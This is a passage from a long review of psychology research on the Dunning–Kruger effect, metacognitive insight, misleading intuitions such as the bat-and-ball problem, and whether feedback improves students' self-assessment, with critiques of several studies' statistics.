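The students first solved 48 puzzles, which measured their skill. They then solved 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their score and rank on those 90. Measuring skill on separate puzzles prevented luck from creating a false pattern.

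The Dunning–Kruger pattern still appeared. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. The confidence ratings then gave three results:

- Students who solved more puzzles discriminated better between their right and wrong answers (a correlation of 0.66 between *d′* and *meta-d′*).
- Their efficiency was no higher (−0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.05).
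- They were more confident, even after the researchers gave equal weight to right and wrong answers (0.30).

The weak students therefore had less information about which answers were right, but they seem to have used it about as well as the strong students used theirs. This is compatible with Jansen and colleagues' findings, because ε, like *meta-d′*, is not adjusted for how much a person knows.

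All students gave similarly low confidence ratings to their wrong answers. The strong students gave much higher ratings when they were right, while the weakest gave only slightly higher ones. The weakest students' average confidence was about 2.3 out of 4, the same as the strongest students' average for their wrong answers.

The researchers argue that 2.3 was an appropriate confidence rating for people who were close to guessing, because good solvers gave the same rating when they were stuck. This shows that weak solvers used the scale in the same way as strong ones, but it doesn't prove that either group was well calibrated, since strong solvers could also have been too confident in their wrong answers.

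McIntosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of Covid scepticism. High scorers were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while low scorers were almost equally confident in both cases. But low scorers' confidence in all their answers was about as low as high scorers' confidence in their wrong ones. The researchers did not calculate efficiency because the test didn't meet the assumptions of the method.

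### Does weaker discrimination inflate people's estimates?

Weak students might be poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and also overestimate themselves, without one causing the other. *Skill and self-knowledge* examined this using path analysis, which divides a correlation among the different routes that could produce it. Skilled people might overestimate themselves less because they score higher, or because they have better insight into their answers.

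For students' estimates of their rank, the result was

−0.54 = −0.69 (through performance) + 0.15 (through metacognition).

A negative number means a route contributes to the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The route through performance therefore accounted for the whole pattern, and the route through metacognition slightly counteracted it. The researchers concluded that their data "clearly refute the dual-burden account".

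That goes further than the path analysis supports. Because overestimation is the estimate minus the performance, the large path through performance mostly shows that students' estimates varied less than their results. The dual-burden explanation is that students couldn't tell which of their answers were right, but the path analysis doesn't establish whether that was the reason.

The analysis also assumed that better insight shifts everyone's error in the same direction. In Jansen and colleagues' model, poor insight pulls people's estimates towards their starting belief, so weak performers guess too high and strong performers guess too low. An analysis that looks for a shift in one direction could average out these opposite effects and find little. In this study, the students as a group scored 77.5 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect) but estimated only 62.4, so for most of them better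 insight should have meant a higher estimate.

The researchers also compared their model with a simpler one that left out metacognition, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), another score that balances fit against complexity. They called the simpler model's advantage "practically infinite". But AIC can compare only models that predict the same data, and the simpler model didn't have to predict the confidence measures. Leaving them out automatically improves the score, which is better when lower. Each measure the researchers removed lowered the AIC by roughly 1,300 to 1,400 points.

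The results for efficiency and confidence are more reliable because they don't depend on the path analysis. They are evidence against the idea that weak reasoners are unusually bad at judging what they know, but they don't rule out the more modest idea that these people have too little information to correct an optimistic guess.

### How far to trust the efficiency measure

Rahnev's results give some reason to doubt that the Edinburgh study would have detected slightly lower efficiency in weak performers. Efficiency tended to fall a little as tasks became easier, which suggests that dividing by *d′* overcorrects and could hide a small advantage among strong performers. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed data from 6,912 people and found that no current measure was fully independent of performance.

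Efficiency is also hardest to measure in the weakest performers. When *d′* is close to zero, dividing by it can produce almost any number. *Skill and self-knowledge* excluded six students because their efficiency was implausibly high, and all six were among the weaker solvers.

The measure of efficiency is also unstable from day to day. Rahnev used data from 70 people who did the same task on six days. The reliability of efficiency between days was only 0.23 with 100 answers a day, and 0.42 with 400. Such noise weakens any correlation, but it can't easily turn a strong positive one into the slightly negative one found in the Edinburgh study. That result therefore makes it unlikely that weak solvers of these puzzles have a large deficit in efficiency, though they could still have a small one.

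### One ability or several?

According to the dual-burden explanation, insight depends on knowledge of the subject, so someone who is good at grammar should judge her grammar answers well but may judge her economics answers poorly. Some people may instead be better at judging their answers whatever the subject. Researchers can test this by comparing people's efficiency in different fields, a measure Fleming and Lau recommend because researchers can't always make tasks in different fields equally hard.

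Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*, compared how well people judged their own answers in tests of visual perception, memory for recent events, and general knowledge of nutrition and global economics. They controlled for performance, partly by using a trivia task that adapted to each person. People who were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones in one field tended to be better at it in others, even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability. The fields shared up to 15–20% of the variation in this skill, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39 to 0.45.

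The link between nutrition and economics was the weakest, although the researchers had matched the two tasks in difficulty and format. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may have different expectations of how much they know about each subject. For instance, someone who cooks a lot might expect to know about nutrition and feel sure of answers that are only guesses.

*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adults. It found a weak general ability and two narrower ones, one for perceptual tasks and one for cognitive tasks. *Intention offloading* found that people's efficiency on one perceptual task was related to their efficiency on another, but not to any of the measures from a memory task.

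Unreliable measurement could make a general ability look weaker than it is. If efficiency on a task has a reliability of 0.42 between days, two tasks done on different days would correlate at only about 0.42 even if they drew on the same ability. In the study of ten tasks, the correlations were higher when researchers reduced noise with a statistical method that estimates everyone's efficiency together.

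These studies suggest that insight depends partly on the person and partly on the field. This counts against the strongest form of the dual-burden explanation, in which knowing a subject and judging one's answers in it are the same skill. If they were, people who perform equally well should have equal insight, and no insight beyond what their performance explains should carry over from one field to another.

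If there is a general ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, people don't seem to know whether they have it. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* asked people how well they monitor their own thinking. People who rated themselves higher were slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on Raven's matrices, which resemble the Edinburgh puzzles. The self-ratings were unrelated to *meta-d′* and efficiency.

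### Low scorers who are confident in their mistakes

Some recent studies support Kruger and Dunning. In May 2026, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien presented a poster called *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* at a psychology convention in Barcelona. In their study, 383 students took a 20-question English test, judged each of their answers, and then gave an overall estimate. The low performers were highly confident in their right and wrong answers alike.

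The Edinburgh puzzle solvers also hardly distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones when they performed badly, but they had low confidence in both, as one would expect of people who know they are guessing. High confidence in both is much closer to what the dual-burden explanation describes.

An earlier study with the same first author is less persuasive. Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Unskilled and unaware*, asked 653 students to estimate their exam performance and then say how sure they were of the estimate. Among low performers, the students with the least accurate estimates were the most sure of them, whereas among high performers such students were the least sure.

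Differences in general confidence could produce both results. Low performers usually err by guessing too high, so their worst estimates come from the most confident among them, who will also tend to feel sure of those estimates. High performers more often err by guessing too low, so their worst estimates come from the least confident among them. Rahnev's data suggest that these differences last, since people's average confidence had a reliability above 0.86 from one day to another.

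The type of task may explain why the English test and the visual puzzles gave such different results. Someone who runs out of time on a puzzle can tell that she has no solution. But an English sentence can sound right to a student who has learned the rule wrongly. If she believes that "between you and I" is correct, she will confidently choose it every time.

Kruger and Dunning meant their explanation to apply to people who know enough to reach an answer that seems reasonable, so a puzzle that leaves weak solvers aware they are guessing may not test it fairly. *Skill and self-knowledge* accepts that people who systematically follow a wrong rule can be both incompetent and confident, but treats them as special cases. The English test suggests such people may be more common in some subjects than in others. To find out, researchers would have to compare mistakes that come from guessing with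 mistakes that come from a wrong rule or a misleading intuition.

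## Why a wrong answer can feel right

Unlike guesses, misleading intuitions give people little warning that they may be wrong, because the answer comes to mind quickly and seems obvious. Psychologists study these mistakes with problems that have one tempting wrong answer. Most people who give that answer could easily show that it is wrong, so a lack of skill can't fully explain why they don't notice the mistake.

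### A quick answer and the check that would catch it

The best-known of these problems comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short maths questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total. The bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people answer 10 cents, according to Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*. Mata, Ferreira and Sherman (2013) show why this is wrong. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs a dollar more, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. To find the right answer, call the price of the ball *b* cents:

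*b* + (*b* + 100) = 110

2*b* = 10

*b* = 5

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

A single addition is enough to catch the mistake. But a person who misreads "a dollar more than the ball" as "a dollar" may add a dollar and 10 cents instead. The total is $1.10, which seems to confirm her answer because 10 cents is correct for the easier problem she solved.

The dual-burden explanation doesn't fit this mistake well, because it concerns people who lack the knowledge to check their work. Nearly every adult can check this answer by adding $1.10 and 10 cents, so we need to explain why so many people don't try.

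### What people use in place of a check

Ackerman and Thompson argue that people can't directly observe how well they are reasoning, so they infer it from clues. The most important clue is ease, so an answer that comes quickly tends to feel right whether or not it is.

Relying on ease is usually sensible. Ackerman (2019) points out in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments* that people solve easy problems quickly and correctly but often get hard ones wrong even after a lot of effort. Ease misleads them when a wrong answer comes to mind as quickly as the right answer to an easy problem would.

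People also tend to be more confident in answers that many others give, and less confident when they have considered several answers. In the bat-and-ball problem, all of these clues are misleading, because the wrong answer comes quickly, many people give it, and most of them probably never think of another.

Some of the clues people use to judge their answers have nothing to do with the particular question. A person who thinks she is good at maths may feel surer of every answer on a maths test. People can also overlook things that do affect their results. Ackerman and Zalmanov (2012) gave some people problems with four options to choose from and asked others to type in their own answers to the same problems. Those with options got more right but were no more confident.

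### The feeling of rightness

In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a way to study how people decide whether to think again. Their two-response method has three steps:

1. The person gives the first answer that comes to mind, as quickly as possible.
2. She rates how likely it is that this answer is right. Researchers call this her feeling of rightness.
3. She sees the problem again and takes as long as she likes to give a final answer.

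Researchers look at how long a person spends rethinking her first answer and whether she changes it. Thompson and colleagues found that quick first answers felt more right, and that people were less likely to reconsider answers that felt right.

In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) repeated this with 40 students and 48 logic problems. Each problem gave two premises and a conclusion, and students judged whether the conclusion followed. For example, if every tiger eats meat and every animal that eats meat is a carnivore, it follows that every tiger is a carnivore. Students rated how right their first answers felt on a seven-point scale.

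| | Answer kept | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average feeling of rightness | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Average time spent rethinking | 11 seconds | 20 seconds |

The stronger a student's feeling of rightness about an answer, the less time she tended to spend rethinking it (a correlation of −0.44). Quick answers also tended to feel more right, but the correlation between response time and feeling of rightness was much weaker (−0.17), so ease is only one source of the feeling. Another is whether the premises are believable, although this doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

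Stewart and colleagues also tested whether a slow response feels less right because the answer was slow to come to mind or because the whole response took longer. They slowed the computer mouse on half of the problems, which added about three seconds to each first response. The average feeling of rightness hardly changed (5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one), and a second experiment with 40 more students gave much the same result. This suggests that the feeling depends on how quickly an answer comes to mind, though students may have ignored the delay because they knew the mouse had caused it.

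*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) also found that the speed of the first answer reliably predicted how right it felt, both on problems with "if" statements and on problems about the make-up of a group.

These correlations don't prove that a weak feeling of rightness makes people think again. A hard problem could weaken the feeling and also take longer to solve. But we would expect this pattern if people use the feeling to decide when to stop thinking. It also shows how someone could miss an easy check, since a person who feels that "10 cents" is right has no reason to do the extra sum.

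Thinking for longer doesn't always make people sure of their answers. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people lowered their standards as time passed and eventually gave answers they were as little as 20% confident in, even when they could have said "I don't know".

### How far the least reflective overestimate themselves

If people stop thinking because a wrong answer feels right, they should also count that answer as correct when they estimate their score. Pennycook, Ross, Koehler and Fugelsang tested this in 2017 by giving 183 people eight questions like the bat-and-ball problem, then asking how many they had got right. On average, people thought they had 5.6 right but actually had 3.9.

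People who got two or fewer answers right averaged 1.4 correct but guessed they had 4.8, more than three times their actual score. People who got seven right guessed 6.4. A second study with 341 people gave similar results.

Pennycook and colleagues argued that regression to the mean couldn't explain these results, because the low scorers' errors were so much larger than the high scorers'. But regression combined with a general tendency to overestimate would also produce this imbalance, as Krueger and Mueller had pointed out, and participants overestimated their scores by 1.7 questions on average. A straight line fitted to everyone's guesses, calculated from the reported correlation and spreads, predicts a guess of about 4.9 for people with 1.4 right answers. The lowest scorers guessed 4.8, so they were no further off than the general trend would predict.

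The researchers also asked people how much they enjoyed hard thinking and how good they were at it. These self-descriptions correlated about as closely with people's actual scores (0.25) as with their guessed scores (0.31). People's descriptions of themselves as reflective may therefore reflect how well they think they reason as much as how well they actually do.

In the second study, Pennycook and colleagues went further and concluded that unreflective people overstate their own reflectiveness. They put test scores and self-descriptions on a common scale, subtracted the self-descriptions from the test scores, and found that the difference correlated at 0.17 with scores on another reasoning test. But this correlation will be positive whenever the two tests are more closely related to each other than to the self-descriptions, as two reasoning tests almost always are. The study shows that self-descriptions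 are a poor guide to how reflective someone is, but not that unreflective people have less insight into this than reflective people do.

Hartman, Glassman and Hartman (2025), in *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, gave a similar six-question test to 53 autistic and 47 non-autistic adults, nearly all of them employed. On average, the autistic group overestimated its score by 0.75 questions and the non-autistic group by 1.85. Hartman and colleagues concluded that autistic employees are less susceptible to the Dunning–Kruger effect.

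Their results support a simpler conclusion, that autistic participants gave lower estimates relative to their scores than non-autistic participants did. The difference was about one question among low scorers, who overestimated themselves less, and about half a question among high scorers. Lower estimates make low scorers more accurate and high scorers less accurate, even if autistic and non-autistic participants are equally good at recognizing their mistakes. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared in both groups, and the small difference in its size could easily have been due to chance.

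Hartman and colleagues also argue that a statistical artefact would have affected both groups equally. That doesn't follow, because one group could be more optimistic than the other. Since the researchers didn't ask participants how confident they were in each answer, they couldn't test whether autistic participants were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Do people sense that something is wrong?

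Wim De Neys and other researchers argue that people who give a tempting but wrong answer often have some doubt about it. The researchers compare two versions of the same problem. The tempting answer is wrong in the "conflict" version, but a changed detail makes it right in the control version. If people had no sense of their mistake, they should be equally confident in both.

In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave 247 students problems like this one. Researchers have descriptions of 995 women and 5 men, and pick Jo's at random. Jo is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out with friends, listen to loud music and drink beer. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman?

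Many people answer "a man" because the description fits a stereotype. But the sample contains 199 women for every man, so the two answers would be equally likely only if the description were 199 times as common among men as among women. In the control version, the researchers swapped the numbers so that both the stereotype and the make-up of the group pointed to a man.

Students got only 20% of the conflict problems right, compared with 95% of the control problems. Yet they were about 10 percentage points less confident on the conflict problems, and the drop was just as large when the researchers looked only at wrong answers. Seeing both versions might have made students suspicious, so the researchers also looked at just the first problem each person solved, and still found a drop.

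A second experiment, with 147 students, tested a different mistake. Students read about Bill, who was described as intelligent, unimaginative and good at maths. Many thought he was more likely to be an accountant who plays in a rock band than to play in a rock band at all. This is impossible, because accountants who play in rock bands are only some of the people who do. Confidence again fell by about 10 points, although the result for the first problem alone could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, confidence fell by about 10 points among 16-year-olds but only 4 among 13-year-olds, which suggests that this kind of doubt develops with age.

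Other researchers have found similar signs. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* lists studies in which people who gave the tempting answer to a conflict problem also took longer and showed more activity in brain areas associated with detecting conflict. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments, including some with the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which people's feeling of having made an error was stronger after wrong answers than after right ones. People in those experiments couldn't change their answers, so the results couldn't show whether the feeling would have made anyone think again.

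### Why some doubt is not enough

People can have some doubt about a wrong answer and still be far too confident in it. De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) found that people who gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem were about 82% confident in it, compared with 97% for their answer to a control version.

Averages like these also don't show how many people felt the doubt. An average drop of 15 points in confidence could mean that everyone lost 15 points, or that one person in five dropped from 97% to 22% while the other four noticed nothing. Later work by Pennycook and others suggests that many people fail to detect the conflict or to respond to it.

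Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, also objects that people may notice that the conflict version is unusual without realizing that their answer is wrong. Mata argues that if they did realize it, they should report low confidence, not just slightly lower confidence.

Mata therefore compared mistakes on problems that have a tempting wrong answer to mistakes on questions that don't. Students in Heidelberg took the Cognitive Reflection Test and a general knowledge quiz of similar difficulty, 59 in the first study and 90 in the second.

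| | Actually right | Thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, reflection test | 62% | 80% |
| Study 1, general knowledge | 66% | 59% |
| Study 2, reflection test | 56% | 78% |
| Study 2, general knowledge | 63% | 53% |

The same students overestimated their scores on one test and underestimated them on the other, so their overconfidence can't have come only from a high opinion of themselves. In both studies, they were about as confident in their wrong answers on the reflection test as in their right answers on the quiz.

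The two tests differ in many ways, so Mata also compared maths problems with and without a tempting answer. In one problem without a tempting answer, people had to work out the price of a piece of fruit from the price of a cake and the total for both. The results pointed in the same direction, but the main comparison could include only the 15 people who gave both right and wrong answers to each kind of problem.

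A fourth study, with 139 students in Lisbon and 20 varied problems, gave clearer results. Students were more confident in wrong answers to conflict problems than in wrong answers to the control versions, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the conflict problems. But they were less confident in those tempting wrong answers than in right answers to the control versions. So De Neys is right that people often sense something, as is Mata that they rarely realize from it that they have made a mistake.

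People who solve conflict problems correctly tend to be very confident. According to Mata, they usually think of the tempting answer too, and are sure of the correct one because they have seen why the tempting one fails. People who get the problem wrong often have only one answer in mind. Mata describes an earlier study in which they became much less confident when they saw the correct answer listed as a possibility, even though nobody told them it was correct.

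As in the dual-burden explanation, the same failure leads people to the wrong answer and stops them from noticing it. But the failure here is that they don't consider another answer, which can happen even when they have all the knowledge they need.

### Seeing bias in everyone else

People who know about such mistakes may still not watch for them in their own thinking, because most people believe that they are less prone to bias than others. Psychologists call this tendency, a form of overplacement, the bias blind spot.

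West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) tested whether able people have a smaller blind spot. In the first of two studies, 482 undergraduates read descriptions of well-known biases. For each one, they rated how likely they were to show it and how likely other students were. The size of the blind spot is a simple difference:

blind spot = rating for others − rating for oneself

Students rated others as more prone than themselves to most of the biases. The researchers compared the size of this blind spot with the students' college admission test scores, Cognitive Reflection Test scores, and answers to questionnaires about how they liked to think. None of these measures predicted a smaller blind spot. If anything, the more able students had a slightly larger one.

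Able students who rated themselves less biased than their classmates might have been right, so West and colleagues also gave participants problems that reveal the biases. Participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, which means a low rating for one's own bias was not a sign of unbiased thinking.

Emily Pronin, who named the effect with colleagues in 2002, offers an explanation that also applies to intelligent people. People judge whether others are biased from their behaviour, but look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts. Someone who neglects the 995 women when thinking about Jo won't find the neglect this way. They will remember only that the description seemed to fit a man, and greater intelligence doesn't help them notice what they left out.

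### Trying to explain how something works

People can also mistake familiarity for understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In their first experiment, 16 graduate students at Yale used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Finally, they answered a question that required detailed knowledge, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and rated their understanding once more.

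The students' ratings fell after they tried to explain the devices, and fell further after the question. Writing about helicopters had shown them how much they couldn't explain, although it had taught them nothing new about helicopters.

In later experiments, Rozenblit and Keil tested whether any demanding task makes people more modest. They asked people about other kinds of knowledge, including the capitals of countries, the plots of films, and how to do things such as bake cookies. Ratings fell much less for these than for devices, whereas a general increase in modesty should have lowered them all by similar amounts.

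Rozenblit and Keil suggest several reasons why explanations are different. People can see many of a device's parts while using it, and may mistake what they can see for what they know. They also seldom have to explain something fully, so they rarely discover what is missing. By contrast, someone who tries to tell the plot of a film soon finds out whether she remembers the ending.

Trying to produce the knowledge also worked as a check in this experiment. The students based their first ratings on a general sense of knowing, and they rated themselves more accurately after the attempt.

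### When a little learning raises confidence too fast

Beginners can also be misled when their first few experiences give them a theory that seems to work. Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning studied this in 2018 by asking people to imagine a world with zombies. Participants looked at the symptoms of 60 patients, one at a time, and decided whether each was healthy or had one of two zombie diseases. For each diagnosis, they rated their confidence and then found out whether they were right. The symptoms were only rough guides, so nobody could get every case right.

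Participants were not overconfident at the start, but after a few patients their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning traced this "beginner's bubble" to theories that people formed from very few cases. Suppose the first two patients with glowing eyes have the same disease. A participant may decide that glowing eyes are a sure sign of it, when they are only slightly more common among people who have it.

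As more cases contradicted these theories, confidence levelled off while accuracy slowly improved, and later confidence began to rise again. This is evidence for an early surge of confidence, but confidence never fell sharply afterwards, as it does in the popular drawing of "Mount Stupid".

Hong and colleagues tested a different kind of brief learning, the few minutes someone might spend reading about symptoms online. They asked 86 students to diagnose imaginary patients with illnesses such as measles and meningitis. One group had no extra information, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout. Students saw each patient's symptoms in three stages, and at each stage they chose one of four illnesses and rated their confidence.

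In the first experiment, all three groups were overconfident on average, but those who had studied the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 16 percentage points larger than in the group without a sheet, and 27 points larger than in the group that kept it.

The five-minute group was about 9 points less accurate than either of the others. It was only about 7 points more confident than the group without a sheet, so more than half of its extra overconfidence relative to that group came from worse diagnoses.

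In a second experiment, the same students diagnosed different patients and could choose whether to see more symptoms. The groups were now about equally accurate, but the five-minute group was still the most overconfident. Its members were also the least curious, asking for more symptoms after the first ones in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. People who stop looking early may miss a symptom that would have changed their diagnosis.

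The study doesn't show that overconfidence falls again as people learn more, because the third group didn't necessarily know more than the second. Its members could look up the answers during the task, while the five-minute group had to rely on memory. To better test whether further study reduces overconfidence, researchers could give some students five minutes with the sheet and others an hour, then take it away from both groups.

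## Experiments that teach the skill, show others' work or give feedback

Students who studied a sheet of symptoms for five minutes were then too sure of their next diagnoses. But when Kruger and Dunning gave students about ten minutes of teaching in 1999, the weakest ones became much more modest. One difference is that Kruger and Dunning asked about answers the students had already given. Other researchers have since looked for a similar change in real courses, where students predict their grades and then find out how they did.

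### Ten minutes of logic

Kruger and Dunning gave 140 Cornell students ten problems based on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In each problem, students saw four cards and a rule, and had to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule. For example, the cards might show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other.

Only a card with a vowel and an even number can break the rule, so we can check each card in turn:

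- A: turn it over, because there could be an even number on the back.
- 7: leave it, because a card with an odd number can't break the rule.
- B: leave it, because the rule doesn't cover consonants.
- 4: turn it over, because there could be a vowel on the back.

The answer is A and 4. A tempting mistake is to choose A and 7, because the rule mentions vowels and odd numbers.

Students in the bottom quarter got an average of 0.3 of the ten problems right and guessed that they had got 5.5. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of four cards, so someone who chose at random would get about 0.7 right. These students scored below that, probably because they had used the same wrong method on problem after problem. Everyone in the top quarter got all ten right.

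Half of the students then read a short packet that explained how to test such rules, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all of them marked each answer on their own tests as right or wrong and estimated their results again. The table shows the findings for the bottom quarter.

| | Taught (19 students) | Untaught (18 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed score before | 5.3 | 5.8 |
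| Guessed score after | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Guessed percentile before | 51 | 55 |
| Guessed percentile after | 32 | No clear change |
| Own answers marked correctly, out of 10 | 9.3 | 3.5 |

Top-quarter students who received the lesson, however, raised their guessed rank from the 78th percentile to the 87th, because they now knew that their method was correct.

The weak students still ranked themselves too high after the lesson, at the 32nd percentile, when the bottom quarter averaged the 13th. They knew they had got almost everything wrong, but may have assumed that many of their classmates had too.

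### Better self-assessment or an answer key?

Kruger and Dunning considered this experiment the best test of their explanation. The lesson came after the test, so it couldn't change anyone's score. They argued that if regression to the mean were the only reason low scorers overestimated themselves, learning logic afterwards shouldn't affect their guesses.

But regression to the mean appears when guesses are only loosely related to scores, and a lesson that reveals the right answers makes guesses match scores more closely. Suppose nobody in a class has any idea how they did, so everyone guesses 5 out of 10. When the teacher hands out an answer key, students who scored 0 lower their guesses by five, and students who scored 10 raise theirs by five. The weak students become much more modest, even though they started with no less insight than the strong ones.

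The logic lesson worked much like an answer key, because a student who knows the method can solve each problem again and compare the result with her first answer. The experiment therefore shows that these students had lacked the knowledge to find their mistakes, an important part of the dual-burden explanation. They also admitted to failing almost completely once they could see it, which is hard to explain if they had only been boasting. The experiment doesn't show that they became better judges of their reasoning in general. To test that, Kruger and Dunning would have had to give them problems that the lesson didn't cover.

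Kruger and Dunning also reported that the lesson reduced overestimation by making students better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Among the weakest students, however, these are almost the same measurement. A student with no right answers marks an answer correctly whenever she calls it wrong, so

answers marked correctly = 10 − answers she thinks are right.

This gives 10 − 6.3 = 3.7 for the untaught students, close to the actual 3.5, and 9.0 for the taught students, close to the actual 9.3. The two measures were bound to change together, so the link between them is not evidence that one caused the other.

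Studies of what people think they know after some teaching have had mixed results. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that introductory education leads people to overestimate the breadth of their knowledge. But in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025), people's confidence rose in line with how much they learned from a text about natural selection. Warning them that the topic was complex did not change their confidence, but a test with feedback before the reading improved their calibration.

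Practice can also make people overconfident. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), more than 90 novice counsellors practised with patients simulated by AI. Before practising, the group that received no feedback underrated their skill at exploring a client's problems by about 12 percentile points, and afterwards they overrated it by about 6. The group that also received feedback showed no clear change.

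### Grading other students' tests

If the dual-burden explanation is right, students who are weak at grammar should also have trouble judging other people's grammar. To test this, Kruger and Dunning invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top, four to six weeks after their grammar test. Each student graded five classmates' tests by estimating how many of the 20 questions each had got right. The researchers chose tests whose scores had the same average and spread as the whole class's, and told the students so.

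The grades that bottom-quarter students gave had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the top quarter. The bottom quarter's grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the top quarter's by about 1.8.

All the students then looked at their own tests again and gave new estimates. The top students ranked themselves higher, because they had seen their classmates do worse than expected. The bottom students had seen better work than their own but didn't lower their estimates, and if anything raised them slightly.

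Kruger and Dunning concluded that weak students can't learn from better work because they don't recognize that it is better. For instance, if Maria grades her classmates using her own answers as the key, she will mark them wrong wherever they disagree with her, even when they are right, so none of them can score higher than she does.

But even perfect grading might not have helped the weak students much. On average, they had guessed that they got 12.9 questions right, and the class average was 13.3. A student who graded her classmates perfectly but still believed she had scored 12.9 would have placed herself just below the middle, when the bottom quarter's average was the 10th percentile. To judge her rank more accurately, she would have had to learn some grammar from her classmates' answers.

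The study also had no comparison group that gave new estimates without grading anyone. The top students might have raised their estimates of their own rank just because they saw their own tests again. The logic experiment makes this less likely, because top students who weren't taught also reviewed their own tests and didn't change their estimates.

### Feedback over a whole course

Students can learn from a grade how well they did even if they can't recognize good work, because the teacher has already judged it. If low scorers mispredicted their results only because they lacked this information, their predictions should become more accurate with each exam.

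Foster, Was and colleagues (2017), in *Even after Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident*, found that students in an introductory educational psychology course overestimated their exam scores, and that their overconfidence didn't decline over 13 exams. On average, students could have avoided most of it by predicting the same score they got last time, but their predictions were unrelated to their previous scores.

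Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, asked 176 psychology students to predict their grades just before each of four exams. Low scorers overpredicted throughout. The researchers describe the errors as stable, but predictions became somewhat more accurate during the semester, about equally among low and high scorers. In one of the two courses, this was because students' scores rose toward their predictions.

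Several teachers have tried giving students more than a grade:

- Miller and Geraci (2011), in *Training Metacognition in the Classroom*, first offered extra credit for accurate predictions but gave little feedback, and nothing improved. In a second experiment they gave more concrete feedback, and low scorers' predictions became more accurate.
- Tomes (2017), in *Online Quizzes, Metacognition, and the Testing Effect*, had students predict their scores on nine quizzes and three exams, and told them how accurate they had been. Their predictions came no closer to their results.
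- Morphew and Mestre, in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Predictions in an Introductory Physics Course*, randomly chose about half of 284 students to receive feedback on their predictions. It didn't make them more accurate, and may have made low scorers more overconfident.
- Dewey, Hite and colleagues gave psychology students a lecture about overconfidence, detailed feedback on their exams and questions to reflect on. Their predictions improved more than those of a comparison group, but they learned no more of the course.

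Tomes reports that the improvement in grade predictions in Miller and Geraci's second experiment came between the first and second exams and then stopped. Tomes also reports that low scorers' predictions became more accurate because they predicted lower grades, not because their exam results improved.

In Tomes's own results, overconfidence had fallen by the final exam. Among students with below-average marks who did few of the quizzes, the average overestimate was 9 points on the first test, 12 on the second and 4 on the final exam. By the end, the students as a group were slightly underconfident. But some guessed too low while others still guessed too high, so the typical prediction was no more accurate than before.

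Tomes suggests that students may need a reward for accuracy, but rewards alone were not enough in Miller and Geraci's first experiment. The two successful programmes in the list gave students a record of their errors along with advice or questions to reflect on. The advice or questions may have helped students decide how to use the record, but neither result shows which part of the programme mattered.

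### When feedback works well

The most encouraging results come from Prague, where Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin (2009), in *How to undo biased self-assessments*, studied about 50 students from Central and Eastern Europe who were competing for places on a graduate economics programme. The students predicted their midterm results in week 1 and again in week 5, just before the exam, and their final exam results in week 9. The student who predicted best on each question won 500 Czech crowns, about five hours of average pay.

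The students' predictions became more accurate, and the weakest students improved the most, partly because they had the most room to improve. Krajč and colleagues also found that predictions had improved before the students got their midterm results, so formal feedback can't have been the only cause. By week 5, students had done homework, heard gossip and seen how their classmates performed in class.

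The setting may explain why these students learned more than the American ones. They came from different countries and knew little about each other or about the standard of the course, so the first few weeks told them a great deal. Students in an ordinary course have usually had years of grades already. Ryvkin, Krajč and Ortmann (2012) later published the research as *Are the unskilled doomed to remain unaware?*

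Feedback also works well when the next task is almost the same as the last one. Nakamoto and Mori (2025), in *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback*, asked 128 Japanese students to type as many 12-digit numbers as they could in five minutes. Each student first set a target. Those who reached it earned 20 yen for every number in the target, and those who missed it earned nothing for the task.

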